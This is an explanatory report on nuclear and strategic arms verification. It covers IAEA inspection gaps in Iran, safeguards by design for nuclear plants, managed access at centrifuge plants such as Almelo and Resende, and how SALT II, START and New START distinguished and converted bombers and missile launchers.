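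IMNA, an Iranian news agency, described these visits as a result of the Cairo agreement. But the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* cites an IAEA report from the same month which found that Iran had taken no steps to implement the agreement. The visits did not include the bombed plants, and Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November.

In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency asked to verify the design of the complex and the material there. Iran refused. It had already said that, under the threat of attack, normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". New US and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, and the agency stopped its field work again.

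Inspectors returned on 1–3 June 2026, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. They carried out an inspection and a design check, and examined updated questionnaires for its three units, which are three of Iran's 22 declared facilities. The IAEA had no access to the other 19 during that reporting period, including ten that the 2025 attacks had not damaged. The Board stressed in a resolution Iran's duty to supply all necessary design information (IAEA 2026).

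Inspectors had again visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the agency's report of 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran cited security concerns and a US reward offer for nuclear information. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency called access "critical" and urged Iran to take "incremental steps". The agency also did not know whether the enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan contained nuclear material, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

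The long gap in inspections damages the agency's design information as well as its material accounts. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contains more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235, and the agency cannot say where it is. The agency's drawings and earlier observations of the bombed plants describe buildings that may since have been destroyed or rebuilt. Returning inspectors will need new declarations and will have to establish a new baseline, probably without having seen any of the repairs.

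### Hidden pipes and unseen changes

With regular access, inspectors are good at finding large, visible differences, such as an extra room, a missing vessel or a rerouted pipe. They are much worse at finding anything inside a wall. The laser scanner cannot penetrate concrete, and in 2009 the tools that might have helped were still experimental. Researchers at two US laboratories combined the scanner with a gamma camera, which maps radiation, and located a concealed one-metre radioactive source imitating a pipe. They did this in an open laboratory, and a measurement took between 30 minutes and several hours. The method would miss a secret pipe that was still empty and uncontaminated.

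The IAEA had also tried ground-penetrating radar, but its unit produced flat images that were hard to interpret, and the results depended heavily on the soil. An improved version found buried waste drums at Hanford, a former US plutonium site, but it would have needed further development to find a pipe inside a reinforced wall.

Once a reprocessing cell is in use, radiation prevents inspectors from going back in to repeat the scan, so they rely on the record from construction and on instruments outside the cell. The radiation also makes it difficult for the operator to alter the cell, which partly compensates for the inspectors' loss of access.

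The hardest changes to catch are those that leave the structure as declared. If a plant's valves and pipes allow two arrangements, an operator could switch to the undeclared one after inspectors leave and switch back before they return, and the plant would still match every drawing. Inspectors would then depend on traces of the process, such as particles on a surface, or on instruments that keep recording between visits. In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and the Natanz enrichment monitor, all installed under the 2015 nuclear deal.

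## Designing nuclear facilities so that they can be inspected

Safeguards by design means planning a nuclear facility from the start so that inspectors can verify it easily. Designers can avoid some of the inspectors' problems, such as pipes hidden behind concrete, before the plant is built.

### Talks before the layout is fixed

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors* (2014) describes who should consult whom at each stage of design. While the plant is still a concept, the designer and the future operator contact the state's safeguards authority, which handles official dealings with the agency. The IAEA looks at how the plant would work and suggests ways to verify it. In the next stage, the agency can sketch accounting areas and measurement points, and the designer can check that the agency's equipment will have space and power. This is also a chance to look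 for diversion paths that no instrument would cover, since closing one off may only require a change to the drawings, such as moving a door.

The state prepares the design information questionnaire once the detailed design is complete. Builders often depart from the plans, so the guide recommends checking whether changes during construction have weakened the safeguards arrangements.

The process is voluntary, and the guide describes it as "a dialogue, not a set of specifications". It adds no duty to those in modified Code 3.1, so a state need not change a layout to make it easier for the IAEA to inspect. A state can therefore meet every deadline and still build a plant that is very hard to verify.

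The incentives to design facilities for inspection are mostly commercial. An operator may face fewer inspection days, and a vendor may find it easier to sell a reactor to a customer whose country has to accept safeguards.

### What a designer can change

Much of the advice concerns ordinary equipment such as cameras and seals. A surveillance camera needs constant light, a reliable power supply, a data cable and a clear view. The designer cannot choose the camera's exact position until the layout is settled, but can plan the cable routes and the holes through walls much earlier. The IAEA wants the attachment points for seals to be part of the original structure, because someone might remove a loop welded onto a finished door and put it back with the seal unbroken.

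Inspectors also need to be able to count items, so each fuel assembly or uranium cylinder should carry a unique, easy-to-read identifier. A reactor site with equipment for replacing individual fuel rods is harder to verify, because the contents of an assembly that looks intact may no longer match the records.

At enrichment plants, the pipes matter most. In its 2019 guide for these plants, the IAEA recommends few openings into the process area, visible pipes between the feed and withdrawal stations, and sampling points that inspectors can reach. If a pipe has to cross an inaccessible space, it should be continuous there, with no valves where an operator could add or remove gas. Sensors can alert the agency when someone opens an access panel. Inspectors also need to follow a pipe from the point where they measure enrichment back to its cascade, so they can be sure which centrifuges produced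 the gas.

A facility's layout can also support surprise inspections. Under a "mailbox" system, the operator promptly logs each cylinder it fills or disconnects, and cannot alter the entry later. It keeps the cylinder in an agreed place and for an agreed time in case inspectors arrive and select it. The system works much better if the designer has set aside floor space for the waiting cylinders and put a scale nearby.

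Some of these measures conflict with what operators want. Flexible pipework, for example, makes a plant easier to run but harder to verify. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs* (Laughter, 2009) describes this problem at Russian-designed centrifuge plants in China, where the operator could easily route gas around an installed monitor. There the IAEA relied on routine inspections, material accounting, a modified form of environmental sampling, and calculations of whether a plant's output matched its separative work.

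Most power reactors shut down for refuelling, which gives inspectors a chance to see the fuel. Canada's CANDU reactors refuel while running, and people cannot inspect the fuel between the core and the storage pool. Whitlock (2024), in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design*, recounts how Canadian researchers helped from the late 1970s to develop instruments that detect fuel leaving the core and count the bundles. These instruments became part of the standard CANDU design.

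Small modular reactors, especially those with unusual fuels, are now a main reason for interest in the practice. In a molten-salt reactor the fuel is usually dissolved in a hot liquid, so inspectors have no fuel assemblies to count. Whitlock, of the IAEA, describes a hypothetical designer whose national regulator recommends early safeguards talks during a pre-licensing review. The parties agree on unattended instruments, remote data transmission and secure sharing of the operator's own measurements. They then develop custom equipment and methods of analysis before anyone builds the prototype. The example shows how the IAEA wants the process to go, but not how well it works.

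### The cost of starting late

The IAEA estimates that safeguards can cost as little as 0.1% of a nuclear power plant's capital cost, or $10 million for a $10 billion plant, if the designers plan for them early. The share would presumably be larger for a reprocessing plant, which handles plutonium in liquid form.

The reactor guide's figures for late changes come from general systems engineering. By the end of conceptual design, a large project may have committed as much as 70% of its design and construction costs. A hypothetical graph in the guide shows the cost of correcting a design rising by orders of magnitude as the project proceeds. This is weaker evidence than recorded costs from a real nuclear retrofit, but the reason for the increase is clear. Running a new cable through a finished containment wall means drilling into a safety structure that the regulator has already approved, and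 the change may reopen the licence. Whitlock similarly describes brackets, conduits and cable openings as minor costs early in a design and significant ones after it is final.

### Two hours' notice at the cascade hall

Enrichment companies have good reasons to refuse to make everything visible, even though that would be simplest for inspectors. Their centrifuge designs are commercial secrets and could help another country make bomb material. The Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. An inspectorate that learned how to build good centrifuges could itself become a proliferation risk.

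For years the two sides could not agree on access. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of recollections from a US national laboratory, a former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors asked to enter the Dutch plant at Almelo and were told they could work only outside the cascade hall. From there they could give no assurance that the operator was not diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level.

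Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017) found that such disputes had delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, who were partners in centrifuge enrichment, made the problem harder by disagreeing about access. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own arrangement with the inspectors for Almelo.

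The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which began in November 1980, brought these three countries together with the United States, Japan, Australia, the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that the participants settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access" to cascade halls after two and a half years of study. Inspectors may make a limited number of unannounced requests to enter, and the operator must let them in within two hours.

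The participants chose two hours, according to Laughter, because they thought this was long enough for an operator to cover proprietary equipment but too short to remove all evidence of illicit activity. Once inside, inspectors look for undeclared feed or withdrawal equipment, undocumented pipes leaving the area, and changes to the declared connections. None of this requires seeing inside a centrifuge, so the operator can mark out an inspection route that passes the important pipes and keeps sensitive equipment out of view.

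The bargain depends on how quickly an operator can undo a change. Pipework designed for easy reconfiguration weakens the assumption that an operator could not restore cascades within two hours, although Iran's same-day reconnection of two cascades at Fordow does not show that it could have done so that quickly. In its 2019 guide, the IAEA also warns that some plants could make a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium faster than experts had previously thought.

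Even with access to the hall at Gronau in Germany, inspectors struggled to use a portable enrichment monitor because the gas pressure was very low, the pipes were narrow and their time there was short. The project had concentrated on detecting highly enriched uranium and did not cover undeclared feed. The IAEA later added measures against undeclared feed, and since 1996 it has also used environmental sampling to look for enrichment above the declared level.

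### The screens at Resende

Brazil's Resende plant was a test of how much an operator could hide from inspectors. Its centrifuges, designed by the Brazilian navy, reportedly have magnetic bearings at both top and bottom instead of the usual single bearing. Brazil said its equipment was up to 30% more efficient than earlier machines and that competitors could copy it if they saw it. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil reportedly worried that two hours would not be enough time to cover the sensitive parts.

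When inspectors came in early 2004, they found parts of the site and its equipment concealed. Arms Control Today reported that Brazil offered to let them test the uranium entering and leaving the plant, as well as the surrounding area. The IAEA wanted to see more, because such tests could miss undeclared feed.

The two sides then tried a compromise. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that three inspectors visited on 19 October under restrictions agreed the day before, partly to find out whether they could do their work under those restrictions. They reportedly saw the pipes and valves but not other centrifuge components, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). Inspectors returned in mid-November to verify the design. In the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission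 said that agreement on the design was the basis for the inspection deal. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) reported that the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, confirmed an agreement in principle on 25 November.

Laughter and Squassoni and Fite describe the main terms:

| Part of the plant | What the arrangement allowed |
|---|---|
| Feed and withdrawal stations | Full access at essentially unannounced inspections, with extra containment and surveillance |
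| Cascade hall | A limited view, which inspectors compare with a validated set of baseline photographs |
| Surfaces in the hall | Environmental samples |
| Centrifuge bearings | Brazil could screen them in the first module of four cascades |
| Radiation measurements in the hall | Not part of the approach |
| Photographs | The operator keeps them under IAEA seal, and inspectors take no images away |

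IAEA officials were reportedly confident that Brazil's arrangement was adequate, probably because the bearings affect how well a centrifuge spins, while the pipes determine where the gas goes. An operator enriching undeclared uranium would still have to feed it in and take it out, and inspectors could watch those points. The photographs let them check for changes to the visible equipment without taking the design back to Vienna. The screens were a concession for the first stage only, and Brazil was to redesign the casings for later modules.

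The screens made it harder for inspectors to judge the machines' capacity, and a plant with more capacity than its operator declares could be used for undeclared enrichment. By the formula used earlier for separative work, one module, with a quarter of Resende's planned capacity, could in principle make enough material for five or six weapons a year. Some observers had estimated that the plant could make enough for six a year, a charge that Brazil vigorously denied.

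Secrecy also fed rumours that Brazil was hiding centrifuge technology it had obtained covertly from Germany or Pakistan. The arrangement could do little to settle the question, because covering a component to protect its design also conceals where the design came from. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, published in *Science* in 2004, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and other countries building enrichment plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

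The IAEA's 2019 guide advises operators to consider covers or curtains only if keeping inspectors out of a particular location would not adequately protect sensitive information. This favours putting sensitive work in a separate room over draping equipment in a hall that inspectors have to enter. Inspectors still need specialised preparation for Brazil's plants, and ABACC, the joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate, announced a course with field exercises for its own inspectors and the IAEA's (ABACC 2025).

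### If the owner means to cheat

An owner can still misuse or rebuild a plant that is easy to inspect. Because designing for inspection is voluntary, a government planning to cheat may also choose a layout that is hard to inspect and justify it on commercial grounds.

A good design forces a cheater to do more work, and to do it where inspectors might notice. If a pipe has no spare valves, the operator has to cut into it to make a new connection. If there are few doors and all are under surveillance, someone has to bring an undeclared cylinder past a camera or disable the camera. The work may also leave particles behind.

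Environmental sampling in Australia suggests how hard it is to remove such traces. Australia ended its centrifuge research at Lucas Heights in 1983, and over about ten years staff cleaned, decontaminated and repeatedly repainted the buildings. IAEA samples still revealed where in the buildings each kind of centrifuge work had taken place, and the average and maximum enrichment. The agency learned this even though Australia had initially refused to show it the dismantled centrifuge parts. But the programme was declared, and the inspectors knew which buildings to sample.

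Design features such as clear views and camera brackets help only while the government lets inspectors in. If it shuts them out, the owner can cut into the pipes without interruption.

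## How SALT II told bombers apart by visible features

Under SALT II, each side checked the other's bombers by satellite, which worked well for counting them. American satellites could resolve details of six inches to a foot in good conditions, according to the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper defending the treaty's verifiability. But a photograph of an aircraft does not show what mission it will fly. The Soviet Union used the Myasishchev bomber, known to NATO as the Bison, as both a bomber and a tanker. It also had an anti-submarine aircraft, the Tu-142, that was closely related to its Tupolev-95 bomber. The United States planned to arm only some of its B-52s with long-range cruise missiles.

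These differences mattered because the treaty set an overall limit and a lower limit within it. Each side could have at most 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, a limit that fell to 2,250 in 1981. Of these, at most 1,320 could be launchers of multiple-warhead missiles or heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km. An ordinary heavy bomber counted only toward the overall limit, while a cruise missile carrier counted toward both. A tanker that could not drop bombs ought to count toward neither.

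### One aircraft and its whole type

Under the type rule, once one item of a type has been tested or equipped with a capability, every item of that type counts as having it. If a satellite photographs one bomber with long-range cruise missiles under its wings, analysts do not have to establish what every similar bomber can carry.

The rule would have been unworkable without exceptions, though. The declarations in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* show that the United States had 573 heavy bombers at signing, three of them equipped for long-range cruise missiles, and 1,046 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles. If those three aircraft had made the whole bomber force count as cruise missile carriers, the American total would have been 1,619, which was 299 over the inner ceiling. The negotiators therefore needed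 a way to distinguish aircraft of the same type by satellite.

### The wording of the exemptions

Article II(3) of the treaty, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1979), lists what counts as a heavy bomber. The list covers the existing American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, along with future types that can perform a heavy bomber's mission in a "similar or superior" manner. It also includes any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles or air-launched ballistic missiles with a range of over 600 km. A medium bomber could therefore count as a heavy bomber if it were equipped for such missiles.

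The treaty defines an intercontinental missile by its range, more than 5,500 km, but it doesn't specify a heavy bomber's mission. It leaves the criteria for future heavy bombers to the Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed compliance. The American delegation had tried to write a definition in 1975, but the argument became so bitter that the chief negotiator ordered his team to stop (Croker, *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*).

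Under the Fourth Agreed Statement to Article II(3), every bomber of a listed type counts as a heavy bomber unless it qualifies for an exemption. Clause (a) exempts an aircraft if it has functionally related observable differences which indicate that it "cannot perform the mission of a heavy bomber". The owner therefore has the burden of showing, through a visible feature, that an aircraft should not count.

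Clause (b) applies the same test to bombers that would otherwise count as cruise missile carriers, except for the four existing types of heavy bomber. These need only have "externally observable differences" from the carriers. The differences need not be functionally related or indicate that the aircraft cannot perform the mission. Clause (c) repeats the arrangement for air-launched ballistic missiles, which neither side had.

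The First Common Understanding adds that a functionally related difference may indicate that an aircraft can or cannot perform the mission. The difference must be verifiable by national technical means, and the parties may take cooperative measures to aid verification.

| Aircraft | Treatment the owner wants | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tanker built on a heavy bomber's airframe | Leave the count entirely | A functionally related difference showing that it cannot do a heavy bomber's mission |
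| Bomber of some other type that also comes in a cruise missile version | Not count as a carrier | A functionally related difference showing that it cannot do a carrier's mission |
| Existing B-52, B-1, Tupolev-95 or Myasishchev bomber | Count as an ordinary heavy bomber | Any externally observable difference from the carriers |
| One of up to 16 aircraft used only for testing missiles | Stay outside the overall total | A functionally related difference from similar aircraft that cannot carry the missiles |
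| Tu-142 in its anti-submarine form | Stay outside the count | Nothing, because the treaty exempts it by name |

The B-52, which made up most of the American bomber force, had an easier test than the functional one, though accounts of SALT II often treat the functional test as if it covered every aircraft. The treaty does not explain why the B-52 had the easier test, but there are two likely reasons. A B-52 without cruise missiles still counted toward the overall ceiling, so confusing it with a carrier affected only the inner limit. It would also have been very hard to show that an ordinary B-52 could not carry cruise missiles, because it had the same wings and much the same bomb bay as the B-52s that did. Under the easier test, the United States could mark the carriers without modifying the rest of the fleet.

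Removing a bomber that had already been counted was harder. Article VI requires the removal procedures for converted bombers to be based on functionally related differences, and leaves the details to the Commission. START I and New START later let inspectors examine conversions up close.

### Why a marker is weaker evidence

A marker unrelated to the mission, such as a painted stripe, shows only how the owner has classified the aircraft, since an unmarked B-52 could carry cruise missiles just as well as a marked one.

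Markers still make declared carriers easier to count and some cheating easier to prove. If every legal carrier has a particular fairing, a photograph of a bomber with cruise missiles and no fairing is evidence of a violation. If legal carriers had no required marker, the same photograph might show a legal carrier. But a satellite has to photograph the bomber while its missiles are attached, and the owner can keep them in storage until they are needed.

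### The Soviet tankers and submarine hunters

When the Soviet Union signed the treaty, it was using 31 Myasishchev aircraft as tankers, about a fifth as many as the 156 heavy bombers it declared. It promised to give the tankers functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, to show that they could not perform a heavy bomber's mission.

The worry was that the Soviet Union could turn the tankers back into bombers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) had raised this possibility, although it put the number of converted tankers at 45 to 50. The treaty does not specify the alteration. Permanently closing the bomb bay would be an obvious choice, since a bomber needs to open it. The six-month deadline never took effect because the treaty never entered into force.

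The negotiators treated the Tu-142 differently, declaring that in its "current configuration", for anti-submarine warfare, it was a different type from the existing heavy bombers and outside the Fourth Agreed Statement. The Soviet Union did not have to add any feature and could improve the aircraft for hunting submarines. The exemption set no precedent for other aircraft. It avoided an argument over what satellite images would need to show, but it gave the United States less to check. The exemption depended on the configuration staying the same, but the treaty did not describe that configuration or say which changes would end the exemption.

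### The fairings on the B-52G

From 1982 the US Air Force equipped 98 B-52Gs with a nuclear cruise missile that could fly more than 2,400 km, four times the SALT II threshold. Each bomber carried twelve, six under each wing. According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, the Air Force also fitted these aircraft with small extensions where the front edge of the wing meets the fuselage. These "strakelets" were meant to identify the bombers as cruise missile carriers under the treaty, which the Senate had not ratified.

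The strakelets met the easier test for existing heavy bombers, although they did not help the aircraft carry or launch a missile. They made a better marker than paint or a missile pylon because a fairing built into the wing root is harder to add or remove unnoticed.

The Air Force later equipped all its B-52Hs as carriers. Each held twelve missiles under the wings and eight in the bomb bay, for a total of 20, the treaty's maximum for an existing type. Once every B-52H was a carrier, no marker was needed to tell them apart.

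Missiles in a bomb bay are harder to see than missiles under a wing. The Mershon Center pointed out that the Soviet Union had always mounted its cruise missiles externally. They were also a different size from its bombs, so carrying them inside would have required visible changes to the bomb bay doors. This difference in size happened to help verification, but a redesigned missile could have removed it.

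A nuclear cruise missile looks the same from outside as a conventional one. Croker reports that in late 1978 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, worried about Backfire bombers carrying cruise missiles that the Soviet Union called conventional. Carter then dropped his opposition to restricting conventional cruise missiles, even though this restricted American ones too. The treaty's definition therefore covers any weapon-delivery cruise missile, whatever its warhead.

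### The same rule for missile launchers

The treaty applied the type rule to missiles with several warheads that can hit separate targets. If either side had flight-tested a missile type with two or more such warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if the type had also flown with only one. Likewise, if a launcher had contained or launched a multiple-warhead missile, all launchers of its type counted toward the inner ceiling.

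The rule was meant to stop a country from cheating by putting multiple-warhead missiles in silos declared for single-warhead ones. Launchers for the two kinds of missile had to be distinguishable by externally observable design features if they were built, converted or significantly changed after the treaty entered into force. Submarines carrying one kind also had to look different from those carrying the other. Programmes already under way were exempt, so some older silos might be hard to tell apart. In two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the treaty counted every intercontinental missile launcher as a launcher of multiple-warhead missiles.

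The type rule was more reliable here than it was for bombers, because a government needs flight tests before it can trust a new arrangement of warheads. The Mershon Center put the number at ten to thirty tests, which radars, ships and satellites could watch. But the military could trust a cruise missile without flying it anywhere near its full range, so the other side might never see proof that it could exceed 600 km.

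The negotiators gave up on telling the Soviet SS-16, an intercontinental missile, apart from the SS-20, a medium-range missile outside the treaty's limits. The SS-20 consisted of the first two stages of the SS-16, and both used the same mobile launcher, so analysts could not have told from satellite images of the launcher which missile it was for. The Soviet Union instead agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, or to produce its third stage.

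### The Backfire's range

The Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, caused the longest dispute. The two sides disagreed over whether the type as a whole belonged on the list of counted bombers, which depended largely on its range. There was no nearly identical counted bomber to tell it apart from.

American analysts tried to estimate the Backfire's range from photographs, as described in The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*. They measured the fuselage, partly by comparing it with aircraft of known size at the same airfield, and calculated how much space it had for fuel. They then used assumptions about the engines and flight profile to convert the fuel into a range. In a 1976 estimate, the CIA and the State Department put the range at 3,525 to 4,150 nautical miles, while the Air Force put it at 5,400. The lower estimate implied a marginal ability to attack the United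 States without refuelling, and the higher one a substantial ability. The actual range was near the bottom of the CIA's estimate.

Everyone could see that the second model, the Backfire B, had longer wings than the first and no longer had the large pods. The experts disagreed about what these changes meant for the bomber's mission, so better photographs would not have settled the argument. George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, argued that the changes increased its range. The CIA cited a NASA study which found that the extra drag of the larger wing cancelled out the benefit.

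The nose probe for refuelling in flight was more clearly related to range, and every Backfire seen up to 1976 had one. But a probe is also useful on long naval patrols, and it gives an aircraft intercontinental range only with enough tankers, of which the Soviet Union had few. The Heritage Foundation expected it to build more, which would have made the argument about unrefuelled range irrelevant in practice.

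In January 1976 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, proposed a compromise that would exempt the 120 Backfires already built and count later ones, but Moscow refused. The compromise would also have reopened the question of American nuclear-armed aircraft based in Europe, which the Soviet Union wanted to count if the Backfire counted. According to Croker, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to include the bomber. Staff in the defence secretary's office regarded it as "the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy bomber".

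The two sides settled on a written Soviet statement outside the treaty. Leonid Brezhnev handed it to Carter on 16 June 1979, two days before they signed. It said that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental range, by refuelling or any other means, and would not increase its production rate. Carter asked Brezhnev to confirm that the present rate was 30 a year. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to answer, and the summit nearly stalled over the number, but Brezhnev confirmed it the next day.

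The promise on range was very hard to check. Adding fuel tanks in the weapons bay could quickly extend the range, and the Mershon Center conceded that the Soviet Union could probably hide such changes, but described the production limit as compensation. The two sides also disagreed about what the promise covered. In August 1979 the White House told the Senate that any significant upgrade in range or payload would be inconsistent with it, and Moscow answered that it was not bound by American interpretations.

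Production was much easier to verify. The CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983) describes how analysts compared photographs taken between mid-June and mid-July each year, when the images were best. They counted aircraft at the factory, test centres and airfields, allowed for losses, and worked out how many the Soviet Union had built since the previous summer. For the four years after Brezhnev's statement, their totals were 30, 31, 31 and 30. The Soviet Union had therefore kept almost exactly to the limit of 30 a year, although the treaty it was attached to was not in force. The two extra aircraft might be a tiny violation or might reflect where the analysts divided the years.

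### Who doubted the scheme

Critics could already point to a limit on a visible feature, silo size, that had failed to limit missile size. SALT I had restricted increases in the dimensions of missile silos to 10–15%, and American officials assumed that this would keep missiles from growing much. The Soviet Union then replaced the SS-11, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, at about 100, without enlarging the silos beyond the limit, as the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) explains. The United States had stated its own definition of a heavy missile, but the Soviet Union had never accepted it. SALT II therefore defined heavy missiles by their weight and the weight they could carry, as well as restricting silo volume.

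The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was less pessimistic than the treaty's opponents. In *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979), it judged that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits with high or fairly high confidence. Limits on what weapons could do were "far more difficult" to monitor, but the committee thought most of them could still be verified with moderate confidence or better. Some provisions, which the public version does not identify, could be monitored only with low confidence.

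The committee expected the Soviet Union to exploit any ambiguity, and found that negotiators had left some provisions imprecise because both governments wanted to keep their weapons programmes flexible. The B-52's easier test may be an example, since it let the United States arm part of the fleet without altering the rest. The committee also warned that the Soviet Union could make monitoring harder by changing its practices in ways the treaty allowed. But it concluded that, overall, the treaty improved America's ability to monitor Soviet forces, because without it Moscow would be free to conceal them much more thoroughly.

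## How START and New START took bombers and missile tubes out of the count

SALT II relied on differences visible to satellites, which left out everything inside the aircraft. START I kept the satellites and added inspectors to check what satellites could not. Inspectors could look into a bomber's weapons bays and examine the points where missile pylons attach.

The treaty defined variants of a weapon as "distinguishable" by "the totality of functional and external differences" that national technical means could observe. If the inspecting side judged that those observations might be inconclusive, differences visible during an inspection counted too, so the owner could not insist that a satellite photograph was enough. Because the test covered all the differences together, no single feature had to prove what an aircraft could do. A missing antenna might help distinguish the aircraft in satellite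 photographs, while a bay too short for a missile gave inspectors the functional evidence.

START I also set technical criteria for heavy bombers. SALT II had left the criteria for future types to its compliance commission. Under START I, a bomber type counted as heavy if any aircraft of that type had a range of more than 8,000 km or was equipped for nuclear cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km. An aircraft's range was the distance it could fly without refuelling, with full tanks and 7,500 kg of weapons, on the most economical flight profile. Satellites cannot measure range directly, as the argument over the Backfire had shown, so the negotiators added a rule based on size. A bomber type that covered more than 310 square metres when seen from above counted as heavy unless its owner could satisfy the other side that it met neither criterion.

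SALT II had exempted the naval Tu-142 by name and required no visible feature. For START I, the two governments exchanged legally binding letters about 37 Soviet naval aircraft of another type, the Bear D. According to the official US *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, these aircraft stayed outside the treaty, but the Soviet Union had to exhibit them to show that they were equipped only for maritime operations, and it accepted restrictions on where it could base them.

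### Bays and joints under START I

START I counted bombers by what they were equipped to carry. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one, and a bomber equipped only for conventional weapons fell outside the main limits. A country could therefore greatly reduce its warhead count by moving bombers from one category to another.

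The conversion rules covered every weapons bay and every external attachment joint, the point where a weapon or its pylon is fixed to the aircraft. How much the owner had to alter depended on the new category:

| New category | What the altered bays and joints must be unable to carry |
|---|---|
| Nuclear bomber without long-range cruise missiles | Long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
| Conventional bomber | Any nuclear weapons |
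| Tanker, reconnaissance or jamming aircraft | Any weapons for use against targets on the surface |

Only a bomber whose type had been in service for more than ten years could become a conventional bomber. The owner did the work at a declared conversion facility, then moved the aircraft straight to a viewing site without flying it. The other side had 20 days to inspect it, and the inspection team leader and a host-country escort signed a factual report of any inspection. If nobody inspected the aircraft, it still changed category when the 20 days ended.

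An owner who no longer wanted a bomber could eliminate it instead. Workers cut off the tail, separated the wings and cut the rest of the fuselage in two. They had to cut the tail and fuselage at places that were obviously not assembly joints, because a mechanic might bolt those back together. The bomber no longer counted once the tail was cut off, which was the first step. The owner still had to finish the job within 60 days and then leave the remains in view of satellites for another 90 days, unless inspectors came sooner.

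### Cutting the missile section out of a submarine

A submarine's missile tubes are part of its hull, which made them much more expensive to eliminate. START I's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items Subject* required the owner to remove the missiles and bring the submarine to a declared facility with its tube hatches open or removed. The tubes stopped counting once the owner had taken off all the hatches and the fairings around them.

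To complete the elimination, the owner then had either 270 days to remove the whole missile section from the submarine or 180 days to cut out the tubes, their reinforcement and all of the hull they passed through. The submarine had to stay visible to satellites throughout this work.

The navy could use the submarine again, but only after filling the gap with a section or hull plating that had no openings for ballistic missile tubes. The submarine also had to look different from a ballistic missile submarine from above. It could not have a vertical launch tube wide enough for the owner's smallest submarine-launched ballistic missile.

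The width of a submarine's missile tubes is unusually good evidence of which missiles it can carry. A missile wider than the tube will not fit, and installing a wider tube means cutting open the pressure hull in a shipyard, where satellites can observe the work for months.

### New START, from choosing a method to recording the result

New START kept the idea of distinguishable variants but gave owners more choice about how to create them. The official US *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that, under Part Three of the treaty's protocol, an owner eliminating a weapon must make it inoperable. To convert a bomber, the owner must make it unable to use nuclear weapons, while a converted launcher must be unable to use the ballistic missiles it was built for. The owner can then use the converted item for other purposes. In either case, the other side must be able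 to confirm the result.

New START changed the test from whether a bay or joint could *carry* a nuclear weapon, as under START I, to whether the bomber could *employ* one. A weapon might fit in a bay and hang from its rack, but the crew cannot use it if they have no way to arm it. The new wording therefore made it easier to rely on electrical changes that leave the bay the same size. New START also used the term "external attachments" where START I had referred to attachment joints, so an owner could alter another part of the attachment and leave the joint alone.

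The owner first chose a procedure. For bombers, it could use either of the two listed in the protocol or devise a new one. It had the same choice for submarine launch tubes, which it could convert one at a time. The owner had to tell the other side that work was starting and which procedure it would use.

For a new procedure, the owner had to give this notification no later than five days after work began. If the other side had questions, the two governments discussed them in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's forum for compliance questions. If asked, the owner had to demonstrate the procedure there with descriptions, drawings or photographs, or on site if both sides agreed. The commission then recorded the procedure. The owner did not have to wait for any of these steps, so the other side could not delay a new procedure by questioning it.

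Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted Major General William Chambers, who was responsible for nuclear integration on the Air Staff, as saying that both parties had to approve the planned B-52 conversion. According to the official analysis, the other side has no veto. Chambers may have been thinking of the practical problem that a conversion is of little use in an arms control treaty if the other side refuses to accept it.

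When the owner converted the first item of a type, it had to hold a one-time exhibition for the other side's inspectors, whether the procedure was new or listed. The owner used the exhibition to demonstrate the method and establish the distinguishing features by which inspectors would recognise later conversions. For a new procedure, the exhibition was required in addition to any demonstration in the commission.

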